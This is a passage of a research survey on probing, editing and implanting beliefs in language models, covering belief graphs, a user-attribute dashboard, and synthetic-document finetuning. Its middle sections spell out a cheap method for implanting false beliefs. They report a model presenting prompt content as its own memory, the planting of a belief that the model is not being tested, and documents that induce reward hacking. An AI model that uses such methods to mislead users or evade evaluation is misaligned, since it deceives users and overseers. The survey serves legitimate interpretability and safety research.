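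Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that people should stop treating models as editable stores of knowledge and should instead update, for example, the documents a model looks up. Hase and colleagues disagree. They argue that developers need to be able to control individual beliefs, for safety among other reasons. If a model can hold coherent beliefs at all, some setting of its weights would give it the corrected belief and everything that follows from it. The failures so far would then mean that researchers have been searching for that setting in the wrong way.

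Defenders also don't need to know what would follow if the moon were made of cheese, because most practical edits concern things like a new prime minister, and many of their consequences are obvious. This is a good reason to work on the problem, but it does little to defend existing methods, which often fail on obvious consequences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in 2024 that models sometimes learn more during finetuning from sources that have proved informative. This is encouraging because it suggests that models may already have some ability to weigh evidence, although a short edit without a source gives them no chance to use it. Engineers can supply more context by finetuning on whole documents that explain a new fact and its consequences, an approach that later researchers have compared directly with AlphaEdit.

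## Graphs of how a model's beliefs depend on one another

Editing one of a model's answers usually changes others that the engineer didn't mean to change. Hase and colleagues used these changes to draw a belief graph, in which each claim is a node and an arrow runs from one claim to another if editing the first changes the model's answer to the second. In slides for a talk, they say they hoped people could use such a graph to judge whether the model's "worldview" was reasonable.

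### Flipping one answer at a time

Researchers start with a model that labels claims true or false. They pick a claim, finetune the model until its answer flips, and then run it on every other claim. They draw an arrow from the first claim to each claim whose answer has changed, restore the original weights, and move to the next claim.

Suppose a model labels all three of these claims true:

- A: A viper is an animal.
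- B: A viper is a vertebrate.
- C: A viper is a reptile.

If an edit makes the model deny A, it should also deny B and C, because all vertebrates and reptiles are animals. If the edit makes it deny B, it should also deny C but can keep A, since many animals have no backbone. Denying C requires no other change. So the graph of a consistent model would have arrows from A to B, A to C and B to C, and none in the other direction.

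Update-transitivity is the share of cases in which changing A also changes C, out of all the cases where changing A changes B and changing B changes C. The viper example has one such case, and changing A does change C, so the score is 100%. If the model still called a viper a reptile after the edit to A, but no longer called it a vertebrate, the score would be 0%.

Hase and colleagues expect a logically consistent model to score 100%, with a caveat, but exceptions are easy to construct. One arises if C is replaced with "A viper is an invertebrate animal", which the model at first denies. Editing B should make the model accept the new claim, because a viper would then be an animal without a backbone. Editing A should change B but leave the new claim false, because a viper would no longer be an animal. A perfectly consistent model would therefore fail on this chain.

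The idea for the graph came from Bayesian networks, an older AI tool that uses probabilities to describe how claims are related, such as how likely an animal is to have a brain if it is a vertebrate. The arrows in a belief graph show only whether an answer switched.

### What the edited models showed

Hase and colleagues built one graph from FEVER, a large collection of true and false factual claims, and one from LeapOfThought, the source of the viper claims. The LeapOfThought graph includes both the starting facts and the claims they entail, so it contains many pairs that should be connected. The third and fourth rows of the table are calculated from the published totals.

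| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Share of all possible arrows | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| Other answers changed by an average edit | 180 | 1,124 |
| Arrows into a claim (95th percentile) | 1,088 | 5,347 |
| Arrows out of a claim (95th percentile) | 390 | 3,087 |
| Update-transitivity | 67% | 24% |

For 5% of the claims in LeapOfThought, the model's answer changed in response to more than 5,347 different edits, over 60% of the total. Some edits also changed the model's answers on very many other claims, and Hase and colleagues describe the edited claims as "core" beliefs.

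The researchers could not make sense of the individual arrows. The part of the FEVER graph they printed includes claims about Middle-earth, the Chrysler Building, *The Daily Show* and the writer of *Despicable Me 2*. They saw no clear reason why some claims were connected and others weren't, and random samples of the graph were no easier to interpret. They call this a negative result about how the model organises its beliefs.

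The arrows are probably not completely random, though. If they were scattered evenly, changing A would change C in about 1.7% of the FEVER chains, far below the actual 67%. But claims that are easy to change could produce this result even if the model wasn't following chains of reasoning. Suppose the model gives a claim about a singer's date of death a probability of 0.51. Almost any disturbance to the weights could push that below 0.5, so the claim will have arrows from all over the graph. When C is a claim like this, changing A is likely to change it, whatever A and B are about. Wrong answers, which are often guesses, did change more easily than right ones. Hase and colleagues put the rates on FEVER at around 4% and 2.5%, although both are higher than the 1.7% average implied by the number of arrows.

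The graph can also miss large effects. A claim whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.55 gets no arrow, because the model still labels it true. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored such changes.

All this makes it doubtful that the arrows show how the model's beliefs depend on one another. An arrow shows that one edit changed one answer. The edit changed weights throughout the model, and those weights contribute to answers about unrelated subjects. A "core" belief may simply be one that takes a larger weight change to flip. In their slides, Hase and colleagues limit their conclusion about logical consistency to "update methods we have currently".

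Researchers could test the arrows by repeating the edits with a different method and keeping only the arrows that reappear. They could also change the weights at random by the same amount as the edits did. If the claim about the singer's date of death flips just as often after random changes, the arrows pointing to it are weak evidence that it depends on the claims they come from. Both tests would take a lot of computation on a large model, since even one graph of 10,444 claims requires about 109 million checks.

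### Asking the model what supports what

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) maps how a model's beliefs depend on one another without editing the model. Its system, REFLEX, is a successor to BeliefBank, which took its rules from existing databases. REFLEX instead prompts the model to identify which claims support which.

REFLEX builds a graph of a model's beliefs around a question, such as whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. It turns each option into a statement and has an 11-billion-parameter model label it true or false. The model labeled both true, with more confidence for the spider. REFLEX then has the model generate premises for each statement, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". It checks separately whether the model labels each premise true and whether, according to the model, the premises imply the conclusion.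 It repeats this for the premises, up to a fixed depth, and adds the negation of every statement. The resulting graphs average over 350 nodes per question.

In this case, the model affirmed both that spiders give live birth and that they don't. A constraint solver searched for the lowest-penalty way to remove the conflicts and rejected the claim that spiders give live birth, which left the giraffe as the answer.

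Even before the solver changes anything, the graph shows exactly where the model failed to draw a conclusion. When asked what happens if ice is heated, the model accepted that the ice would melt, that melting would result in a puddle, and that these two claims together imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. But it denied that heating ice leaves a puddle.

Kassner and colleagues scored consistency in the same way as for BeliefBank. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 85.7–88.2% to 95.9–96.6%. Again, the solver made a large gain almost inevitable. Accuracy hardly changed, with the biggest difference a rise from 74.0% to 75.0%. On one set, leaving out the links between claims and their negations lowered REFLEX's consistency from 96.1% to 90.4%, more than leaving out any other type of rule. This suggests that many of the conflicts were between a claim and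 its negation.

Among 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, the graph lacked a necessary rule in about 30%. For example, when asked which organ a human can't survive losing, REFLEX chose a lung over the liver because the graph had no rule that people can live with one lung. Incorrect beliefs caused roughly another 30% of the errors, and bad rules about 10%. In one bad rule, the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

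The graph is a reliable explanation of REFLEX's answer because the solver calculates the answer from it. Kassner and colleagues make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. An arrow shows only that the language model endorses an inference when asked. People often endorse a good argument for something they came to believe in another way. Similarly, the model may have accepted the statement about giraffes only because the words often occur together.

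One test would combine the two kinds of graph. A researcher could edit the model to deny that a giraffe is a mammal, then ask again whether giraffes give live birth. If the answer changed, and similar edits about other animals did not change it, the model's original answer would seem to have depended on the premise. If the answer stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because current edits often fail to carry over even to obvious consequences.

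Kassner and colleagues found the graphs very useful for understanding their system's mistakes, but they did no formal study of whether other people would.

### A dashboard of what the model assumes about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, a dashboard for people to use while they chat. It shows the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, seems to attribute to the user. Each attribute starts as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the dashboard shows the most likely category with a percentage, which the user can fix at 0% or 100% to see how the chatbot's answer changes.

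The readings come from linear probes. Labelled conversations with real people were hard to find, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write training conversations with imaginary users of each type. The system adds the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and applies the probe to the activations at its last word. On conversations held back from training, these probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Probes that read the activations at the end of the user's own message were right 91% to 96% of the time, which suggests that the model represents these attributes even without the added sentence.

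Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy generally rose in later layers, which they take as a sign that the probes did more than pick up information from the raw text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, examines this kind of inference and argues that a probe's score means little without two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve without the model, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is

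(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 95% and the ceiling is 97%. If a simple classifier given only the user's words scores 60%, the probe gains 35 of the 37 points available above that score. If the classifier scores 93%, the probe gains only two of four. Garg compared four well-known probing results, including one about users' demographics, with a floor calculated from the input text. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. The dashboard's high accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that the model has formed a view of its user, since the imaginary users' wording might reveal much of the answer.

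Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's activations changes its answers. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They got two answers to each question by pushing the activations towards opposite categories, then had GPT-4 judge which answer went with which category. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time when they pushed with the probes that read the end of the user's message, and 80% to 93% of the time when they used the probes behind the display. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The dashboard therefore uses a slightly different direction in the activations to control the model than it uses for the display.

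In one rather troubling result, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights, although a user's status has no effect on airline schedules. The example doesn't show whether the chatbot's belief about the flights had changed or only what it told a user it treated as poor.

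These interventions show that the directions can influence answers, but a strong artificial push may have effects that the activations don't have in an ordinary conversation. Removing the direction would be a better test than strengthening it. If the model normally gives richer and poorer users different answers, and the difference disappears without the direction, the model was relying on it. Researchers could also write conversations in which style and facts conflict, such as one where a retired professor writes like a teenager but mentions her pension. A probe that responds to style would give the wrong age.

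The percentage TalkTuner shows is the probe's confidence, and its designers chose the categories. They removed a non-binary option because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The 19 people who tried TalkTuner liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Most had a background in science or technology, so other users might react differently.

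### Belief records that agents keep outside the model

The graphs and the dashboard all date from 2024 or earlier and use models with at most 13 billion parameters. More recently, some designers of AI agents have tried to make an agent's beliefs visible by having it write them down.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system called CHAL, in which several agents debate questions where a better argument could in principle defeat any position. Each agent keeps a graph with a thesis at the top, supported by claims, which rest on assumptions, evidence and definitions. The agent gives each of these supporting items a strength between 0 and 1. No claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on, so a successful attack on one assumption can weaken everything that rests on it. The agent revises its graph by adding or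 changing single items, which leaves a record that people can inspect.

The strengths look like credences, and Giovannelli and Kent say that one can interpret them that way. They expect other agents to attack inflated ones. The strength of the thesis is different, because the system calculates it from the number of claims, n, and their average strength:

thesis strength = average strength × n/(n + 1)

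Under the default formula, three claims, each with a strength of 0.8, give the thesis a score of 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.60. Adding a fourth with a strength of 0.7 lowers the average strength to 0.775 but raises the thesis's score to 0.62. A thesis with a single argument can't score above 0.5, even if that argument is conclusive. Since the agents also work to maximise this number, a viewer should read it as a score in the debate and not as the agent's confidence that the thesis is true.

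*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a record for groups of agents that manage computer systems, made up of a shared log of observations, which agents can add to but not alter, and a separate graph of each agent's beliefs. Each graph stores every belief with the time it was formed and links to the observations or earlier beliefs that led to it. For example, an agent might infer from a log entry that a server is down, and so conclude that it should redirect traffic. If the first inference proves wrong, the system can trace and repair the beliefs that depended on it without wiping the rest of the agent's memory. The links also help to expose beliefs that lack evidence. So far, He and Yu have reported only preliminary results from simulations.

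Such a record is useful for checking what an agent has written down and what it cites as its reasons, but it doesn't show whether the agent acted on those reasons. He and Yu's design assumes that the links are correct, although the system itself has to work out which parts of the context mattered. As with BeliefBank, the record can also differ from the answers the underlying model gives when queried without it.

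The links are easier to test than arrows inside a model, because an experimenter can change the record. She could delete the entry about the server and its supporting evidence, then run the agent again from the same point. If it still redirects the traffic, the entry probably wasn't the reason. She could also compare the record with the model's token probabilities after each step, using the method that *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* applied to Twenty Questions. If the agent wrote that the server was down while the model gave that claim a low probability, the record would be a poor guide to what the model would do without it.

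## Implanting beliefs with training documents and testing their depth

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers use one model to write thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, then train another model further on them. The documents are meant to provide the context that a single-sentence edit, such as one made with AlphaEdit, leaves out.

Rowan Wang and colleagues published the method in April 2025. That October, in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared their own version of it with prompting and with AlphaEdit. One of the false claims they implanted was that the standard oven temperature for a cake is 450°F (232°C), when it is 350°F (177°C).

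### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A bare claim leaves many questions open, a problem Hase and colleagues had raised about model editing. If gravity weakened faster with distance, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same. The description can specify which, and it can make an odd claim easier to accept. In one training text about cakes, the extra heat produces a dark crust, quick and even rising, and a caramelised flavor.

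A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, then writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 per claim to generate. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the next token in both.

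The web pages are included because a model trained only on the synthetic documents brings up their subject in conversations about other things. One model that had learned a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when someone asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. To reduce this further, the researchers put a short marker at the start of every synthetic document and did not train the model to predict it. The model still learns the claim, but it seems to learn to raise the subject after the marker, which ordinary users never type.

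Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see what made them effective. Stating the claim more directly and keeping every document consistent with the description helped a lot. The documents' realism and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them mattered much less. The variety of the documents hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it strongly affected whether a model used the claim elsewhere. This may partly explain why edits built from single sentences spread so poorly.

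### Four grades of plausibility

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and sorted them by how much a model already knows that conflicts with them.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What the model knows against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the end of the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Before the end of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
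| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

Claims that the model already found plausible were easier to implant. Before implanting each claim, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions about it and recorded the token probability it assigned to the false option. This probability explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most later tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well.

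Belief in most claims began to appear with between 2,000 and 10,000 training documents, and egregious claims needed more. For one egregious claim, the rate of belief was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same total amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

Scores for the most recent events are hard to interpret. The researchers chose newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and wrote false versions in which they didn't happen. Because the real events were surprising, the false versions were often more plausible to the model, and its answers fitted them even before the implant training.

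### Putting the claim to use

Slocum and colleagues call their overall measure belief depth, and it has three parts: whether a model uses an implanted claim in other contexts (generality), whether it keeps the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its activations for the claim resemble its activations for things it really learned.

To test generality, the researchers set tasks that depend on the claim without asking about it. For the cake claim, a practical task was to write code for a smart oven. Another task asked about a consequence of the claim, the safety rules about heat in a commercial bakery. A third asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because hotter ovens wear out faster. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers left out answers too vague to judge, so the published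 rates describe only the clear ones.

For comparison, the researchers also tried to implant each claim with a system prompt, which is instructions placed before the user's first message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 prompts for each claim, and they kept the most convincing one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence facts and turned each into an edit, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

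Models usually applied the implanted claim after prompting or document training, though much less often in practical tasks if the claim was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit did badly on all three tests. Another implanted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios, which a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi had supposedly discovered in 2018. When someone asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the prompted and document-trained models both recommended them and cited Marconi. The model edited with AlphaEdit listed arguments on each side and didn't mention the claim.

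The comparison is a little unfair because AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short object and was not designed to implant a whole story. Slocum's team tried adding more edits per fact, but this did not consistently improve the results. Editing methods also often fail on the obvious consequences of simple facts, so the mismatch between AlphaEdit's design and the task probably explains only some of the gap.

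### Doubt, critique and debate

A model that believes the cake claim should maintain it under some pressure. In one test, a system prompt begins, "You were just finetuned on something false," and tells the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model reads a passage that recommends 450°F and has to identify what is wrong with it. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argues against the claim over four turns and might object that the crust would burn before the middle set.

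Document-trained models kept most of their implanted claims in all three tests. The instruction to doubt lowered their rate of belief only slightly, whereas prompted models gave up their claims much more often. Published transcripts about a Kansas vote show the difference. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The implanted claim was that it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the instruction to doubt, the document-trained model repeated the false result, while the prompted model answered that the amendment had been defeated. When asked to find the error in a passage containing the false result, the prompted model recalled that 59% had voted against the amendment. The document-trained model raised a minor objection about a six-week abortion ban and again concluded that the amendment had passed.

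Prompted claims collapse because a prompt doesn't change the weights. The model can still recall the true result of the vote, and the false one exists only in the context, where a request to answer honestly or find a mistake gives the model a reason to disregard it. Document training changes the weights the model uses to recall the vote, so if it checks its memory, it is likely to produce the false result again, along with supporting details. Prompted models may also drop the claim partly out of obedience, since an instruction to say what they really believe conflicts with an instruction to treat a falsehood as true.

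The debates are weaker evidence than they seem. In the Kansas debate, the document-trained model's opponent mostly argued that such a narrow result could not have had such immediate legal effects. That argument is poor, and someone who correctly remembered a close vote would have been right to resist it.

Better evidence had more effect. Belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when the researchers made it look as though a web search had returned a full description of the truth. But when they showed an unedited model a search result that supported the falsehood, it often accepted the falsehood, and for most kinds of claim the change was about as large. Authoritative documents therefore seem to change an implanted belief about as easily as one from ordinary training. This counts in favor of the implant, but it also suggests that models' beliefs in general aren't very firm.

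Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on six of the claims and tried four methods of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, but none consistently reduced its belief in them. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues point out that developers may not have trained models to use reasoning to question what they take to be facts, and that future training could change this.

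### Why the law of gravity comes apart

Researchers trained a model on documents about a false inverse-cube law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two masses reduces the force to an eighth. Under Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², the force falls only to a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

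The two requests probably draw on different parts of what the model has learned. Solving a physics problem takes a formula, and training on thousands of documents has made the inverse-cube formula the easiest to retrieve. When asked for a critique, the model looks for conflicts, and most of what it learned that conflicts with this formula survived finetuning on one claim. That material ranges from biographies of Newton to the fact that planets keep to stable orbits, which they wouldn't do under an inverse-cube law. Very little else depends on how Kansas voted in 2022, so the model finds almost nothing that conflicts with a false claim about that vote. It can also infer from the wording of the critique request that the text contains a falsehood, and the law of gravity is the obvious candidate.

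The researchers also showed models the full true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was correct, and the results were similar. For egregious claims, neither prompted nor document-trained models often chose the false description. On Schwitzgebel's account, the gravity model is an in-between case, though anyone who had given it only physics problems would have concluded that the implant had worked.

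### What the probes add

To test the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claim. On a question about cakes, for example, an implant succeeds only if the probe labels the answer "450°F" true and the answer "350°F" false. Document-trained models did well on this test, except with the most egregious claims.

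Prompted models also passed the probe test, even though their claims collapse under challenge. This is a serious problem if the test is meant to distinguish belief from going along with a prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that most of the earlier probes they tested rated a wrong answer that followed an instruction above a right answer that broke it. That can't explain the result for document-trained models, because they had no instruction in the context to follow. When the researchers added a prompt telling the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe readings also fell more for prompted claims than for document-trained ones. But the probes worked less well on ordinary chat than on multiple-choice questions, and in chat they rated many of the false claims as true even in the unedited model.

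A stricter experiment looked for any direction in the activations that would reveal the implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which it had received no new training. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested it on the remaining one. They included the implanted true claims to keep the probe from merely detecting which claims came from synthetic documents. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, including the subtle and egregious ones, but missed every false claim about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Without the implanted true claims, the probes detected more of the false claims about earlier events.

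Slocum's team concludes that the most plausible implanted beliefs are "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge, meaning no single direction separates them. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because there might be a direction that a probe trained on 59 subjects didn't find, or one that would appear only in a larger model.

The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the claims that are detected, either. To see what such a probe was responding to, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can try to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Some of the features that pointed towards "false" responded to the kinds of text one would hope for, such as conspiracy theories and wrong statements about geography. Another responded to impossible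 scenarios, like floating an elephant with helium balloons. But two features that pointed towards "true" responded to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have detected that the model had learned a claim as a surprise.

These probes therefore cannot settle whether a model believes an implanted claim. They would be more convincing if they met Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, for example if steering the cake model along the probe's direction made it write code that set the smart oven to 350°F again.

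### Belief or thorough imitation

Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that document-trained models are not simply pretending that a false claim is true, though the training might still only teach them to write as people would if it were. When an unedited model was told to pretend, it kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, a pretending model also gave up subtle claims and claims about past events much more often than a document-trained one.

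The researchers also trained models to pretend to believe a claim. In every training conversation, they used a prompt to tell the model that the claim was false and that it must act as if the claim were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer showed any belief in the claim. This shows that finetuning can teach a model to pretend without affecting what it says when it isn't pretending. But the pretense depended on a prompt, so removing the prompt would not stop a model that had learned to pretend all the time.

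Warnings without an instruction to pretend had much less effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims, even when a longer notice pointed out exactly what was false. The same kind of model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. A person who read thousands of articles with such a notice would be unlikely to end up convinced. The training therefore doesn't work by getting the model to weigh evidence, which matters if beliefs have to respond to evidence, as Helton thinks.

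The sceptic's argument also applies to everything else a model has learned. The model also learned that cakes bake at 350°F by predicting documents. If the implanted claim is imitation because of how the model acquired it, then so is the original one. Slocum's tests measure how closely an implanted claim resembles ordinary knowledge, not whether ordinary knowledge amounts to belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a related point about researchers who hope to create known false beliefs to test lie detectors. Checking that an implant has worked requires the same methods as checking whether any model believes anything, and it raises the same worries about role-play and changes of context.

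One experiment makes imitation harder to rule out. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its system prompt, so that new claims wouldn't require more training. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag, then put new claims in the tag. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

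In one case, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995, and a user asked how old the company was. The model began its reasoning by writing that it remembered this founding date, then calculated an age of 28 years, although the date came only from the prompt. A model can evidently learn a general habit of presenting what it has just read as its own memory, and it would then pass many tests of generality.

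When users twice insisted that a claim was wrong, the model gave it up more often than models trained on documents about that single claim. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on about 90% of the claims after training on 1,000 or more, but it did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time. Slocum's team had found that ordinary document training worked at least as well on larger models, so the tag method may be a poor guide to how well document training will work on larger models.

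Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, after which it matched single-claim training on some tests. They warn that the reward may have taught the model not to mention its source without changing how strongly it believed what the tag said. To get evidence beyond behavior, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words surfaced strongly in the original model when the tag contained a falsehood, but in the trained models they surfaced about as little as with true facts. They also surfaced less in the trained models when the falsehood was outside the tag, though the effect was smaller, so part of the change may be that the models had become less sceptical in general.

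### Side effects and dual use

Training on a single claim can have a similar side effect. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts and a made-up river were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about one claim largely lost the ability to tell real things from invented ones, although their scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed. This may be because the documents are full of invented experts and institutions. The model trained on many claims with the tag kept most of this ability. A researcher who tests the cake model with questions about ovens could therefore mistake a general readiness to believe things for one well-integrated false belief.

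Most of these experiments concern isolated facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* studied political views instead, by fine-tuning on conversations in which people stated liberal or conservative beliefs. The effect on a model's answers weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but the training still affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

Researchers want to implant beliefs for several reasons. A model that falsely believes nobody is testing it may behave as it would in real use. Developers could replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Researchers also implant beliefs to build model organisms, which are models with a known hidden behavior that others can use to test detection methods. The same techniques could make a model give users false information that it believes, and the documents cost only tens of dollars per claim.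 Sutradhar and Roger raise this dual-use concern and say they see their method as a research tool, not something for deployed models.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, already uses document training outside research. It reports that training Claude on synthetic documents in line with the principles it has written for the model makes misbehavior less common in staged tests. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments with documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored. Training on these documents could make the behavior more or less common, even though they contained no demonstrations of it.

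Two weaknesses currently make implanted beliefs easier to expose. A deployed agent with web access may come across the truth and drop the implanted belief, and Slocum and colleagues note that developers who relied on the belief would have to keep such evidence away from the agent. A model asked whether it has any surprising beliefs will also often state the implanted one. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the many expressions of surprise in the training documents, which a more careful writer could leave out.

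## Can a model report its own internal states?

When a model names its implanted belief as a surprising one, it might be reporting something about itself, or the training documents might only have tied the claim to the word "surprising". The same doubt applies to anything a model writes about itself. Its training text includes many diaries, interviews and novels in which people describe their thoughts, so it can write convincingly about an inner life whether or not the description matches anything inside it. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that a report is accurate, and researchers need cases where they know the right answer independently of the report.

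### Answering about vipers and answering about oneself

A model may not need to examine its internal states to report a belief about the world. If someone asks "Do you believe that vipers are vertebrates?", it can work out whether vipers are vertebrates and put "I believe" in front of the answer. People usually do the same. As long as the model is sincere, such a report will usually be correct, but it adds nothing to a plain answer about vipers.

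A model can take a similar shortcut when asked how sure it is, by judging how good the evidence about vipers is. This is less reliable, because the model's own confidence may be higher or lower than the evidence warrants. But the model can't work out where its belief came from, or why it holds it, by thinking about snakes. Sutradhar and Roger's model got such a question wrong when it said it remembered a founding date for Apple that it had just read in its prompt.

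### What makes a report introspective

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a report is introspective if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. A true report can fail this test. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The description is correct, but the model gives it only because its developers trained it to, and would give the same one if they had secretly used a different architecture.

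Siyuan Song and colleagues consider the causal test too weak. A model could pass it by noticing that its text looks odd and working out its own temperature (the setting for how randomly it picks tokens), which anyone else reading the text could also do. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the model can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same text could not.

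Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, sets four conditions for a model's report of its own internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That causal link must be internal, so a model doesn't qualify if it concludes that it is obsessed with bread by reading its own earlier answers. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before putting it into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about", as it would without the stimulation, and then write "love" because that is now the most likely word. The report is accurate and its cause is internal, but the model didn't recognise the state before reporting it. Lindsey says that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

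### Planting a concept

Lindsey put a concept into the model himself so that he would know in advance what it should report. He recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a direction that represents bread. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the direction to the activations while it answered.

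An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model reported detecting a thought before it named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 concepts. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best, succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

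Even Opus 4.1 failed most of the time. With a weak injection it usually detected nothing, and with a strong one the concept dominated its response, so that injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

The same injections did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose right answer was no, which suggests that they don't simply make the model more inclined to say yes. The model might also say yes because that lets it talk about the injected concept. To test this, Lindsey told it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections. Explaining the experiment to the model probably helped, though. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of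 yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

Lindsey also tested whether models could tell an injected concept from something they had read. He injected a concept while a model processed an unrelated sentence, and all the models did much better than chance at both naming the concept as a thought and copying the sentence correctly. Models that process images may be less reliable. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into such models. In one condition, a model reported the injected concept as something visible in the picture in 49% of trials and correctly reported it as a thought in 2.7%.

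### Noticing without identifying

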